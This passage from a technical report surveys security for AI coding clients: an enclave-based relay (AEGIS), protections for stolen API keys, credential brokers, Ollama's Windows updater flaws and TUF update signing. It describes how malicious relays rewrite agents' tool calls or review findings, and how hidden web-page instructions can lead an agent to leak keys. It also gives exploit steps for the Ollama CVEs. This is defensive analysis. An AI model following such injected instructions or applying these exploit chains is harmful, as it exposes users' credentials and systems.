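4. The sidecar checks the hardware's signature and compares all three values with what it expects.
5. If everything matches, the sidecar sends the request and the user's key for the relay. Otherwise it sends nothing.

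The program's digest reveals altered code, and the random number reveals an old attestation. The certificate's digest stops the operator from presenting a real enclave's attestation while receiving the traffic on another machine.

The enclave sends requests only to providers on a list built into the program, and it forwards requests and responses unchanged. Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined: rewriting a command, swapping a package, waiting for a trigger and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. Each attack requires access to the plain text, which the operator no longer has, so the four failures are not independent evidence.

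For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. An ordinary relay running the same code added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. The total rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

The protection depends on several assumptions:

- The enclave hardware must be sound. Researchers have broken other enclaves by observing side effects such as timing, and Xie and colleagues exclude these attacks.
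- Public CAs must not issue a false certificate for a provider, because the enclave accepts any valid certificate for the provider's name.
- The provider must be honest. AEGIS delivers a malicious response as faithfully as a good one.
- Whoever reads the source code must notice any backdoor in it.

The trusted part of the relay is only 851 lines long, so a developer can realistically read it. In a trial with ten planted faults, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A developer who uses a coding agent to review the code should connect the agent directly to its provider, because a malicious relay could otherwise rewrite the findings.

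### Comparing provider signatures and enclaves

| | Provider signatures (sign-c) | Enclave relay (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Provider and user | Relay operator and user |
| When the client checks | Before it executes a tool call | Before it sends a request |
| Can the operator read prompts and passwords? | Yes, unless the optional encryption is on | No |
| Can the operator alter tool calls undetected? | No | No |
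| What the operator still sees | Everything, or with encryption at least the model name | The user's key for the relay, the provider, token counts, message sizes and timing |

The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal information about a response. Providers usually stream responses in small pieces, and researchers have already reconstructed text from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. A relay operator is well placed to do this, and AEGIS doesn't yet disguise the lengths.

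When several relays form a chain, a signature made at the provider exposes changes by any of them, whereas AEGIS protects only the relay it runs on. Xie and colleagues connected AEGIS to three services, including OpenRouter, which is itself a relay and reads the request after the enclave forwards it.

A dishonest operator also has no reason to install AEGIS. Its main benefit is that a careful user or a company's security team can refuse every relay that fails the check. Signatures require the provider to act, but the operator only has to pass them on.

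In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed tool calls. The MCP specification at the time had no such feature either. No major provider appears to have started since. When Crosley revised his article in October, he still wrote that providers had not yet shipped signed responses, but he relied on the April finding. In November, Wu and colleagues discussed signatures only as a research proposal.

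### What developers can do now

The simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider. Developers who need a relay should choose an operator they could hold to a contract and leave command approval on. They should also keep passwords out of the files an agent reads, since neither approval nor a signature would stop a relay from copying them. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them.

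A company can avoid an unknown operator by running its own relay, but the relay then holds the company's provider keys in one place. LiteLLM, a popular open-source relay, had a flaw that let any logged-in user make it send those keys to an address of the user's choice, according to Crosley. LiteLLM checked requests for forbidden settings, such as a new provider address, but missed some, including settings nested inside other fields. Crosley mentions no attacks that used the flaw. He recommends upgrading to version 1.97.0 or later, and replacing the provider keys if anyone the company doesn't fully trust had access to an affected version.

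## Making a stolen API key less useful

An attacker can steal an API key through a missing certificate check, a wrong address or a malicious relay. An ordinary key isn't tied to a person or machine, so a stolen one works from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

Thieves probably use stolen keys most often to run a model at the owner's expense. A thief may also be able to read files stored with the provider, and sometimes to use other services. For example, Anthropic hosts agents that can log in to a company's code repository with credentials from a store called a vault. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that vaults belong to a whole workspace, which is also what an API key usually covers. Anthropic says the API never returns the stored secrets, but a thief with a workspace key could presumably start an agent that uses them.

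Thieves often don't need to intercept API keys, because they can find them in public code. The security firm GitGuardian counted 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, as cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). GitGuardian used its own detector, and many of these secrets may no longer have worked.

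### Scopes, spending limits and allowlists

The easiest improvement is to restrict what a key can do. OpenAI lets customers limit a key to certain functions. Since 27 August 2026, Anthropic has offered keys that act as one person or service account (an identity for a program), and customers can restrict them to a single workspace. These keys stop working when the person or service account leaves the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Administrative keys are an exception. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* says every such key in the Claude Console has full access to the administrative functions.

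A spending limit caps the bill, but a thief who uses up the allowance also shuts out the owner. The protection depends on what the limit covers. Anthropic's session budgets, introduced on 7 August, cap spending in one session of a hosted agent, so a thief with the key could start another.

Customers can also give a key an expiry date. Anthropic added this option on 8 July, and Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys. Neither change affects existing keys, which have had the most time to leak.

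An IP allowlist makes the provider refuse requests from network addresses that aren't on the list. Anthropic has offered one in beta since 5 November. An attacker in a café could still steal a key but couldn't use it from their own server. However, an attacker on the office network may share the office's public address, and malware can send requests from the employee's laptop.

### Short-lived tokens

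With workload identity, a program proves where it is running instead of presenting a stored key. For example, a company could use it for a coding agent that runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

1. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token that names the repository and the branch.
2. The agent's client sends this identity token to the model provider.
3. The provider verifies GitHub's signature and compares the names with a rule the company has set up.
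4. If they match, the provider returns an access token. The client sends it with each request and repeats the exchange shortly before it expires.

Anthropic introduced workload identity on 4 May 2026 and made it generally available by 17 June, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Customers can choose a token lifetime between one minute and 24 hours, and the setup wizard now suggests ten minutes. OpenAI limits access tokens to one hour, according to its *Workload identity token exchange*, and each expires no later than the identity token behind it. The relay OpenRouter also accepts such tokens in place of its own keys, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

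A short lifetime doesn't restrict what the token can do. By default, Anthropic's tokens give the same access as a workspace API key, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. A company's rule for which jobs can get a token can also be too broad. If it accepts every branch of a repository, anyone who can push a branch and start a job there can get a token. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* therefore recommends that rules require exact matches.

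Companies that switch to workload identity also need to remove and revoke their old keys. Anthropic's client libraries use a key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` instead of workload identity if both are available, so a company that forgets to remove the variable will keep using the old key without warning. Codex, where this feature is still in beta, uses workload identity even when a key is set.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

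Suppose a company replaces its API key every 90 days and revokes the old one. If a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief can use the key for an average of 45 days. A token that expires after 15 minutes, stolen at a random moment, works for an average of 7.5 more minutes, or 1/8,640 as long.

| Case | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Key, and nobody notices the theft | 45 days | 90 days |
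| Key, and the owner revokes it three days after the theft | 2.95 days | 3 days |
| Token that the thief copies once | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Malware that requests new tokens for 30 days | About 30 days | 30 days and 15 minutes |

In the last case, the malware runs on the agent's machine, so it can request tokens in the agent's name. It needs 2,880 of them over 30 days, one after another. Rotating an ordinary key wouldn't help either, because the malware could read each new key.

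The token's advantage returns once the company removes the malware. A copied key still works until the next rotation unless somebody thinks to revoke it, while a copied access token expires within 15 minutes. The attacker may also have copied the identity token, which they could exchange from another machine. Anthropic limits an access token to twice the remaining life of the identity token. If the identity token has 60 minutes left and the attacker makes the last exchange when *r* minutes remain, their access ends after

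60 − *r* + min(15, 2*r*) minutes.

The maximum is 67.5 minutes, at *r* = 7.5, assuming Anthropic accepts the same identity token more than once. Under OpenAI's rule, access would end after 60 minutes.

An on-path attacker or a relay doesn't need to request tokens, because the client sends it each new one. A short token lifetime helps only after the attacker or relay stops receiving the client's traffic.

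### Mutual TLS

In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs the handshake with its private key. An attacker can't reuse the client's signature for another connection, just as they can't reuse the server's.

RFC 8705, an internet standard from 2020, extends this protection to tokens. The service that issues a token writes a digest of the client's certificate into it. The API then accepts the token only on a connection where the client has presented that certificate, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

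OpenAI offers mutual TLS without this link. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a customer uploads a CA's certificate and activates it for a project or the whole organisation. Requests must then come with a client certificate from that CA as well as the usual key or token. Clients can also exchange their certificate for a short-lived token, but OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* says the token works with any other certificate the customer's settings accept.

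Suppose a payroll program and a support chatbot both have certificates from the same company CA. An outsider who steals the payroll program's token can't use it without a certificate from that CA, but an attacker who controls the chatbot can send the token with the chatbot's certificate. An API that binds tokens to certificates, as RFC 8705 describes, would refuse this request because the token would be bound to the payroll program's certificate. Activating a separate CA for each project, and none for the whole organisation, would also reduce the risk.

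OpenAI doesn't check whether a client certificate has been revoked. If a thief copies the private key, the company has to exclude that certificate in its settings or deactivate the CA, which would cut off every other program that relies on it.

Mutual TLS also conflicts with relays and company proxies that decrypt traffic, because they don't have the client's private key and so can't use its certificate to authenticate to the provider. A company that uses both mutual TLS and a decrypting proxy has to exempt the provider's mutual TLS addresses from decryption or give the proxy its own certificate.

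### Tokens bound to a client's key

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 defined in 2023, gives a similar protection without client certificates.

1. The client generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the client requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The issuing service writes a digest of the public key into the token.
3. For each API request, the client signs a short proof containing the address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token.
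4. The API checks that the proof is recent and that its key matches the digest in the token.

The proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so an attacker who intercepts a request could hold it back and use its proof to send a different prompt to the same address. They would need a new proof for every further request, provided the API rejects numbers it has already received.

OpenAI says its workload identity tokens don't use DPoP, and Anthropic's examples show clients sending ordinary bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The closest equivalent to DPoP on a large model platform is Amazon's request signing, which is older. Clients of Amazon's cloud, including its model service Bedrock, can use a secret key to compute a code from each request, including its content. The code expires within minutes, and clients never send the key itself. But Bedrock also accepts bearer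 API keys, which lack this protection.

The table compares what attackers can do with each kind of credential. An on-path attacker can do these things only if a certificate check has failed.

| Credential | On-path attacker | Relay | Malware on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | Use it anywhere until the owner revokes it | The same | The same |
| Key with limits | Use it within those limits | The same | The same |
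| Short-lived token | Use it until it expires, then take the next one | The same | Request new tokens |
| Token bound to a certificate | Read the request, but not use the token | The same | Use the client's private key, and copy it if it is in an ordinary file |
| DPoP token | Send one altered request per proof | The same, if the proof names the provider's address | Sign new proofs, and copy the private key if it is in an ordinary file |

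None of these methods authenticates the answer, so an on-path attacker or a relay can still send the agent a forged tool call.

### What the providers offer

As of autumn 2026, OpenAI's documentation describes these features but mostly doesn't give their release dates. The features listed for the three cloud platforms predate 2026.

| Service | Credentials that expire on their own | Further restrictions |
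|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Tokens of up to one hour | Client certificates, IP allowlist |
| Anthropic API | Tokens since 4 May 2026, keys with an expiry date since 8 July | IP allowlist, in beta since 5 November |
| Amazon Bedrock | Temporary AWS credentials and short-term keys | Signed requests, AWS access policies |
| Google Cloud | Access tokens, normally one hour | Google Cloud access policies |
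| Microsoft Azure | Access tokens, normally 60 to 90 minutes | Azure access policies |

OpenAI's guides describe mutual TLS as a regular feature, but a help page still calls it a beta. According to *mTLS Authentication*, xAI offers it to enterprise customers on request. Google's simpler Gemini API for developers mainly uses API keys.

Customers can also access Anthropic's models through cloud platforms' own login systems. Claude Platform on AWS opened on 11 May 2026, and a similar service on Google Cloud followed on 22 October. Customers of the AWS service can generate short-term keys from their AWS credentials. But according to AWS, these keys last 12 hours by default, which is 48 times as long as a 15-minute token.

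### Keeping the key away from the agent

An agent can also leak a key. If a user pastes the key into a chat, copies may end up in the conversation history, logs and the agent's long-term memory. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page might then get the agent to reveal the key.

A credential broker keeps the key outside the agent's environment and adds it to outgoing requests. Docker's *Credentials* describes a system in which an agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the developer's computer. The variable that normally contains the API key holds only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request to the provider's domain, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real key.

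A broker of this kind also protects the key when a project file redirects the agent to an attacker's address. The request still goes there, with the prompt in it, but the proxy doesn't add the key because the domain is wrong.

Anthropic has offered a similar broker for its hosted agents since 9 June 2026. Customers register a key and the domains that may receive it, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. They can also choose an unrestricted setting that lets the broker insert the key into requests to any host the agent's network policy allows. Under that setting, an attacker who tricks the agent into sending the placeholder to their own server would receive the real key.

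The broker can replace placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. Restricting it to headers seems safer. Otherwise, an agent tricked into posting the placeholder as a public comment on an approved site could publish the real key.

### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran Python code in the product's sandbox and gave the code access to one connector (a stored login for one service) at a time.

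With the GitHub connector, the code made an authenticated request without ever holding the key. The researchers then looked for credentials in places where an attacker might:

- The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained no recognisable secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
- Three websites that repeat whatever they receive returned no credential.
- OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connector was active, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there.
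- Two internal addresses where cloud machines can get credentials did not respond.

All 16 security checks gave the expected result. The other connector, for the economic database FRED, didn't work because the vault was set to put the key in a header, whereas FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a configuration fault, not a security failure. But it weakens their leak tests with that connector, because they had no successful request to confirm that the vault was using the key.

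The study is more a functional check than an attack. It tested only one product, searching for known key formats in known places. It did not try redirects, tampering with address lookups or a compromised destination.

The vault also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. If a connector is allowed to delete repositories, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can delete them without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues, relying on their own judgment rather than measurements, rated the risk from connectors with too much access at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. They rated the risk from a key pasted into a prompt at 25 without the vault and 4 with it.

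None of the 16 checks presented the vault with a bad certificate. A broker opens the connection that carries the real key, so it has to validate the destination's certificate because the agent can't. Coder's AI Bridge Proxy, which also forwarded users' keys, failed to do this. A customer can test a broker by storing a dummy key for a test server whose certificate has the wrong name. The connection should fail before the server receives the key.

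## How client applications update themselves

Most desktop and command-line AI clients download their own updates, often in the background. If an attacker can tamper with an update, the client installs the attacker's program and runs it with the user's permissions, so the attacker does not need to steal a key or forge a tool call.

### The steps of an update

An updater is the part of an application that installs new versions. It typically works in seven steps, and an attacker may control some of the input to each.

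| Step | What an attacker may control | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the latest version | The update server's address | A fixed address and certificate validation |
| Receive metadata | The version number, download link and digest | A signature on the metadata, a version check and an expiry date |
| Download | The file's content and length, and the response headers | A size limit and certificate validation |
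| Verify | The file and any signature that comes with it | A check against a publisher's key or name that the client already has |
| Stage (save until installation) | The file's name and folder | A name the client chooses itself, inside a folder other users can't change |
| Install | The staged file, if another program has swapped it | A second signature check just before running it |
| Restart | Whether the new version starts at all | A test of the new version, with the old one kept as a backup |

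Many updaters download a file but install it days later, when the user next restarts the application. An updater that checks the file only at download will miss any tampering before installation.

For the last step, the updater library Synqro runs a health check right after it replaces the program, and restores the old version if the new one fails. This is useful, but if the check required a network connection, an attacker could presumably block the connection to keep a client on an old version.

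### Two flaws in Ollama for Windows

Ollama is a popular open-source program for running models on your own computer. Researchers at the security firm Striga found two flaws in the updater of Ollama's Windows app. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* gives the fullest account, based partly on answers from Striga's co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk.

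CVE-2026-42248 is a missing signature check in Ollama's Windows updater. The updater called `verifyDownload()` after each download. That function contained only `return nil`, which in the Go programming language means that no error occurred, so every file passed. The macOS version did check the signature.

CVE-2026-42249 is a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker choose where a program saves a file. The updater named the staging folder after the response's ETag header, a label servers use to identify a file's version. It didn't remove `../`, which means "one folder up", from the label. A server could therefore send an ETag that made the updater save the file outside the staging folder, in any folder the user could write to.

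An attack that combines the two flaws works like this:

1. Windows starts Ollama when the user logs in, and Ollama asks for updates in the background. Both are default settings.
2. The attacker's server offers an update. It sends a malicious program with an ETag that leads to the user's Startup folder.
3. Ollama saves the program there. `verifyDownload()` reports success, so the cleanup code that should delete an unsigned file never runs.
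4. At the next login, Windows runs everything in the Startup folder, including the attacker's program. Windows shows no warning because the file lacks the Mark of the Web, a tag that browsers attach to downloads.

The program runs again at every login until someone deletes it. The user has no chance to refuse because Ollama for Windows installs updates silently, as Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska (2026), noted in its advisory.

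The missing signature check was enough on its own to run an attacker's code. In that case the malicious installer goes into the normal staging folder, and Ollama runs it at the next start without checking it again. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), this version of the attack isn't persistent, because the next genuine update overwrites the staged file. But a program that runs even once with the user's rights can make itself persistent by copying itself into the Startup folder.

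### Who could have carried out the attack

The attacker has to control the response Ollama gets when it asks for an update. Dmitruk named three ways to do this:

- Break into Ollama's update infrastructure.
- Redirect one computer by changing the variable `OLLAMA_UPDATE_URL`, the computer's local list of host names, or its trusted root certificates.
- Intercept the connection and present a forged certificate that the computer accepts.

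Breaking into the update infrastructure would do by far the most damage because it would reach every Windows user who had left automatic updates on. Redirecting a single computer requires some existing access to it, so an intruder would mainly do this to keep that access.

Interception seems harder than Hartmann (2026) suggests in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, where he considers it well within reach on hotel or conference Wi-Fi. Neither he nor Striga reports that the updater skipped the certificate check, and someone running such a network doesn't normally have a certificate for Ollama's domain that Windows accepts. They would need a wrongly issued one, or the private key of a CA that a company had added to the laptop.

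Ollama users often hear that they should let only programs on the same machine connect to Ollama. Hartmann points out that this protects against attackers who connect from outside, but doesn't help here because Ollama itself opens the connection.

CERT Polska rated both flaws 7.7 out of 10 on the newer severity scale, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42248 Detail* and *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*. The scores are based on an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network. They cover interception but not a breach of the update server, so 7.7 may be too low for the worst case.

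Nobody has reported a real attack that exploits Ollama's missing signature check for updates. MITRE's *Missing Signature Verification for Updates in Ollama* (2026) reports that CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 29 April 2026, but CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42248* now lists a public demonstration.

### Tested versions and inspected versions

In its advisory, CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as tested and vulnerable, and warns that other versions might also be vulnerable. Dmitruk described the testing more narrowly, saying that CERT Polska ran the complete attack on version 0.15.1.

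Striga then searched the source code of every release for four features that the attack depends on, including the empty `verifyDownload()` function and the unfiltered ETag. All four were present from 0.12.10, when Ollama adopted a rewritten desktop app, to 0.22.0. The inspection is convincing because Ollama had not changed the vulnerable functions anywhere in that range, although running an attack is normally better evidence than reading code, since some other part of the program might block the attack.

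### The fix

Ollama has fixed both flaws, but it took 104 days from Striga's report to the change in the source code.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Striga reports the flaws to Ollama's security address and gets no reply |
| Early March | CERT Polska takes over after about five weeks |
| 29 April | CERT Polska publishes its advisory, with no fix available |
| 11 May | Ollama adds the fix to its source code |
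| 12 May | A test version, 0.23.3-rc1, includes the fix |
| Between 12 May and 8 June | Ollama releases version 0.23.3 |

LazyCat's *版本历史记录* (2026), an app store's version history, gives a date for the test version. It also lists a test version of 0.30.7 on 8 June, so 0.23.3 must have come out before then. Ollama's release notes, reproduced in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, confirm that 0.23.3 contains the change. They describe it only as "app: harden update flows" and don't mention a vulnerability or a CVE number.

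The vulnerability databases are also out of date. OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), last modified on 12 August, still lists 0.17.5 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. A scanner that relies on this range would wrongly report version 0.20 as safe. Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so people who update regularly have had the fix for months.

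On Windows, `verifyDownload()` now uses the operating system to check the installer's signature, then checks that the signer is "Ollama Inc.", according to Hartmann. The second check matters because any software company, even one set up by an attacker, can get a code-signing certificate. To fix the path traversal flaw, Ollama now uses a digest of the ETag as the folder name, rejects suspicious file names and confirms that the final path lies inside the staging folder.

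Ollama's updater checks the company's name and doesn't pin the certificate, so Ollama can renew its certificate without breaking the updater. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* warns against pinning Microsoft's own certificates. Microsoft found in tests that some applications fail when Windows' signing certificates or algorithms change. In 2027, Windows will start moving to signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

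Anyone still on an affected version should download the new installer manually from Ollama's website, because the old updater would fetch the fix without checking it. For users on 0.17.1, this was the only way to update, because that version would not update automatically, according to the 0.17.4 release notes.

Before the fix came out, Dmitruk advised users to turn off automatic downloads. Ollama had added that setting in 0.17.1, so users of earlier versions had to block the app's network access instead.

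### Why HTTPS is not enough

HTTPS was the only thing protecting Ollama's Windows users from a malicious update while `verifyDownload()` did nothing. But HTTPS doesn't help if the file on the server is malicious, as with the tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace.

A signature on the file closes this gap, provided the vendor keeps the private key away from the download server.

### Replaying and withholding signed files

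In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old but genuine version of the program that contains a flaw. The attack works because that version's signature stays valid even after the vendor finds the flaw.

Ollama could be an example. The installer for 0.23.2 came from Ollama but contains the faulty updater. Hartmann's description of the fix mentions signature and path checks but no version check. If the updater doesn't compare versions elsewhere, an attacker who controls the update server could first send 0.23.2. Assuming Ollama signed that installer, it would pass the new signature check. The old updater would then accept any malicious file. Nobody has reported testing this.

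A client needs a signed statement of which version is the latest, because refusing versions older than the installed one does not protect it from every outdated version. Suppose a user has version 5.0, the latest is 5.3, and 5.1 introduced a serious flaw that 5.3 fixes. An attacker can offer 5.1, and the client will accept it because it is newer than 5.0 and has a valid signature.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending yesterday's signed statement that 5.0 is the latest version. The client accepts it because the signature is genuine and the statement was true yesterday. Comparing version numbers cannot detect this, so the client needs to check how old the statement is.

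### The Update Framework

TUF addresses both attacks by dividing the vendor's signing work among four roles. Each role signs its own metadata file, which has a version number and an expiry date.

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys usually are | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each needs | Offline, with several people | Replace every key and take over the system |
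| Targets | The name, length and digest of each downloadable file | Offline | Approve a malicious file, which clients reject until the snapshot and timestamp files refer to it |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Often on a server | Nothing until the timestamp file refers to the new snapshot |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file, usually with its digest | On a server | Hide new releases until the last genuine snapshot file expires |

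The vendor includes the first root file in the application's installer. To update, the client does the following:

1. It looks for a newer root file, in case the vendor has replaced any keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which is small and changes often. It checks the signature and expiry date, and rejects a lower version number than it has seen before.
3. If the timestamp file names a new snapshot, the client downloads the snapshot and checks it against the timestamp file.
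4. It downloads the targets file and checks that its version number is the one in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the update itself and compares its length and digest with those in the targets file.

The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining files that were never current at the same time. A large vendor may have separate targets files for its app, plugins and command-line tool, all with valid signatures. Without a snapshot, an attacker could offer today's app with last year's plugins.

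In a fast-forward attack, an attacker who has stolen the necessary keys publishes metadata with a very high version number, so clients reject the vendor's next real release as a rollback. The Update Framework lists this among the attacks a client must withstand. The vendor recovers by replacing the stolen keys, which causes clients to discard the version numbers signed with them.

### A freeze attack that expires

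Suppose the vendor of a desktop AI client signs a new timestamp file at midnight and noon every day, and each file is valid for 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, an attacker takes over a download server and saves a copy of the current timestamp file, which the vendor signed at noon. That file expires at noon on Wednesday.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday the vendor releases version 5.1, which fixes a serious flaw. The attacker's server continues to send Tuesday's file, so clients that use this server still treat 5.0 as the latest version. The file expires at noon. The attacker can't change its expiry date without the timestamp key, so every check after that ends in an error. The attacker has hidden the update for three hours. With this schedule, they could hide a release for just under 24 hours at most.

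The expiry date turns a freeze that nobody notices into an error, but somebody still has to act on that error to get the update. A background updater that only writes the error to a log file therefore gains little from the expiry date. The client should try another server and, if that fails too, warn the user. It also needs a correct clock, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make the freeze last longer.

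Nmap's *TUF client spec*, an early version of the design, already required the update to end with an error if any metadata had expired. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signatures this requires "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says they address a narrow threat. They also create work for the vendor, who must keep the signing server running because a day's outage stops updates for everyone. For AI clients the protection still seems worthwhile, because a vendor can choose a validity of a few days, which limits how long a freeze can last and leaves time to repair the server.

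### One stolen key out of three

TUF also lets a vendor require several signatures for one decision. If a role has a set of keys *K* and a threshold *t*, the client accepts a file *m* only if

|{*k* ∈ *K* : Verify(*k*, *m*, σₖ) = valid}| ≥ *t*

where σₖ is the signature that belongs to key *k*. In words, at least *t* different keys must have signed the file.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold one targets key, and the threshold is two. A thief copies Ana's key from her laptop and signs a targets file that lists a malicious update. Clients reject the file because it has only one valid signature. Signing it twice with Ana's key doesn't help, because clients count each key only once.

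The vendor then publishes a new root file that lists Ben's key, Chloe's key and a new one for Ana. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, which applies TUF to developer tools, describes the checks on such a file. Its version number must be exactly one higher than the previous file's, and it must have enough signatures under both the old root file's rules and its own. A client that has been off for a year therefore checks every root file it missed, one at a time.

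The benefit is large if thefts are independent. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. But if all three keys are on the same build server, one break-in may be enough to steal them all, and the threshold adds almost nothing.

A signature threshold can't stop a malicious update that the vendor's staff unknowingly sign, for example after someone tampers with the source code. Attackers can also use exposed signing certificates to sign malware that never passes through the vendor's updater.

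### What Windows and macOS check

Both major desktop operating systems have their own signature checks, which vendors sometimes confuse with update security. Windows code signing, called Authenticode, relies on trusted CAs to vouch for publishers, according to Packt's *Authenticode digital signatures*. If a user downloads and opens an unsigned installer, Windows SmartScreen may block it. Foundry's *ID 564662* describes how SmartScreen blocked version 7.0v1 of the 3D painting program Mari, whose installer the company had forgotten to sign.

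SmartScreen mainly checks files with the Mark of the Web. An updater that downloads a file itself may not add the mark, and Ollama's didn't. If the mark is missing, the updater can start an unsigned installer without warning, so the application has to request the signature check itself.

On macOS, Gatekeeper checks for a developer's signature and for notarization, meaning Apple has scanned the program for known malware. It too mainly checks files that carry a download tag, so a Mac application's updater also needs its own check, which Ollama's Mac version had.

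Neither system guarantees that a signed program is safe. Security Boulevard's *Hijacking Ollama's Signed Installer for Code Execution* (2025) reported that attackers could hijack Ollama's signed and notarized installer to run their own code. A maintainer had told the researchers in December 2024 that a fix was in progress, but more than six months later the latest version was still vulnerable.

### What AI clients document about their updaters

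According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can choose between a channel that delivers new versions immediately and a stable channel that is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. The command `claude doctor` shows the result of the latest update attempt, which helps users tell a failed background update from having no update to install.

Some smaller projects describe their file checks more openly. According to Altostrat's *Supply chain and updates*, the company's desktop client, Studio, is code-signed and notarized, and verifies updates with SHA-512 digests.

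CodexAppManager is a community tool for OpenAI's Codex. Its *Windows signing and verification* document explains that the Windows installer has no Authenticode signature, so SmartScreen may warn users the first time they run it. Later updates carry a separate signature, which the tool's own updater checks. The first installation is the weakest point, because users can check the installer only against digests that the project publishes with each release.

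| Client | Installs updates by default | Documented check of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama for Windows, 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 | Silently | None that worked |
| Ollama for Windows, from 0.23.3 | Silently | Authenticode signature from Ollama Inc. |
| Altostrat's Studio | Not compared here | Code signing and SHA-512 digest |
| CodexAppManager on Windows | Not compared here | The updater's own signature |

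A vendor's description is weaker evidence than a test. Code can also mislead. Ollama's Windows code appeared to check signatures because it called `verifyDownload()`, but the function did not check them. The simplest test is to offer the updater an unsigned file, a file validly signed by another company, and an old genuine version, and confirm that it refuses all three.

### For and against automatic updates

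The main argument for automatic updates is speed. Arntz (2026) reports in *Update Windows* that Microsoft's October 2026 updates fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers were already exploiting. Few people could judge that many fixes individually. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

On 24 February 2026, Ollama released version 0.17.1, which fixed a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory, including API keys. The release notes didn't mention the fix, so anyone who relied on them to decide whether to update had no reason to hurry. When the researchers published the details on 2 May, users who had updated promptly had already been protected for 67 days.

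The main argument against automatic updates is that a compromised updater can deliver a malicious release to most active users within a day. If users update by hand, the release spreads more slowly, and somebody may discover it before most people have installed it.

Even legitimate updates can break working software. *Ollama models not loading after update (dual RTX 3060)* (tsp, 2025) describes a case from October 2025 on a computer with two graphics cards. After Ollama updated itself to 0.12.4, models stopped loading without any error message. Version 0.12.5 didn't help, but going back to 0.12.3 did. A strict ban on older versions would have prevented that fix. A better rule is to let the user install an older version deliberately but never let the updater do so on its own. A vendor that wants to withdraw a bad release for everyone can publish the old code under a higher version number.

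A possible compromise is for clients to wait a short time before installing updates. The tampered Claude Code extension was on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, so a client that waited one day would have avoided it. But a delay also postpones security fixes. If a vendor releases ten a year, a client that always waits a week runs for up to 70 days a year with a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Vendors could exempt urgent fixes from the delay, though an attacker who controlled the release process would mark the malicious version as urgent. Requiring an additional signature for urgent releases would make that harder.

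Automatic updates are the better choice for most people if the client verifies the publisher's signature and does not automatically install older versions. Known flaws in AI clients are common, while attacks through a vendor's own updater appear to be rare. A company with many developers can reasonably update a small group first and the rest a few days later, as long as someone is responsible for releasing urgent fixes to everyone immediately.

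## Exposed signing keys and compromised dependencies

An updater that checks the publisher's signature relies on the publisher to keep its private key secret and to sign only clean files. If Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) returns "valid", someone with access to the private key signed exactly the bytes in *m*. That person may have stolen the key, or the publisher may have unknowingly signed a file containing malicious code added during the build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program.

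A dependency is an outside package that a program or its build process uses. If attackers compromise one, their code can often read any signing keys stored on the build server. In spring 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the popular Axios, TanStack and LiteLLM packages. The Axios and TanStack attacks exposed OpenAI's signing keys, and LiteLLM is an AI client library.

### Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

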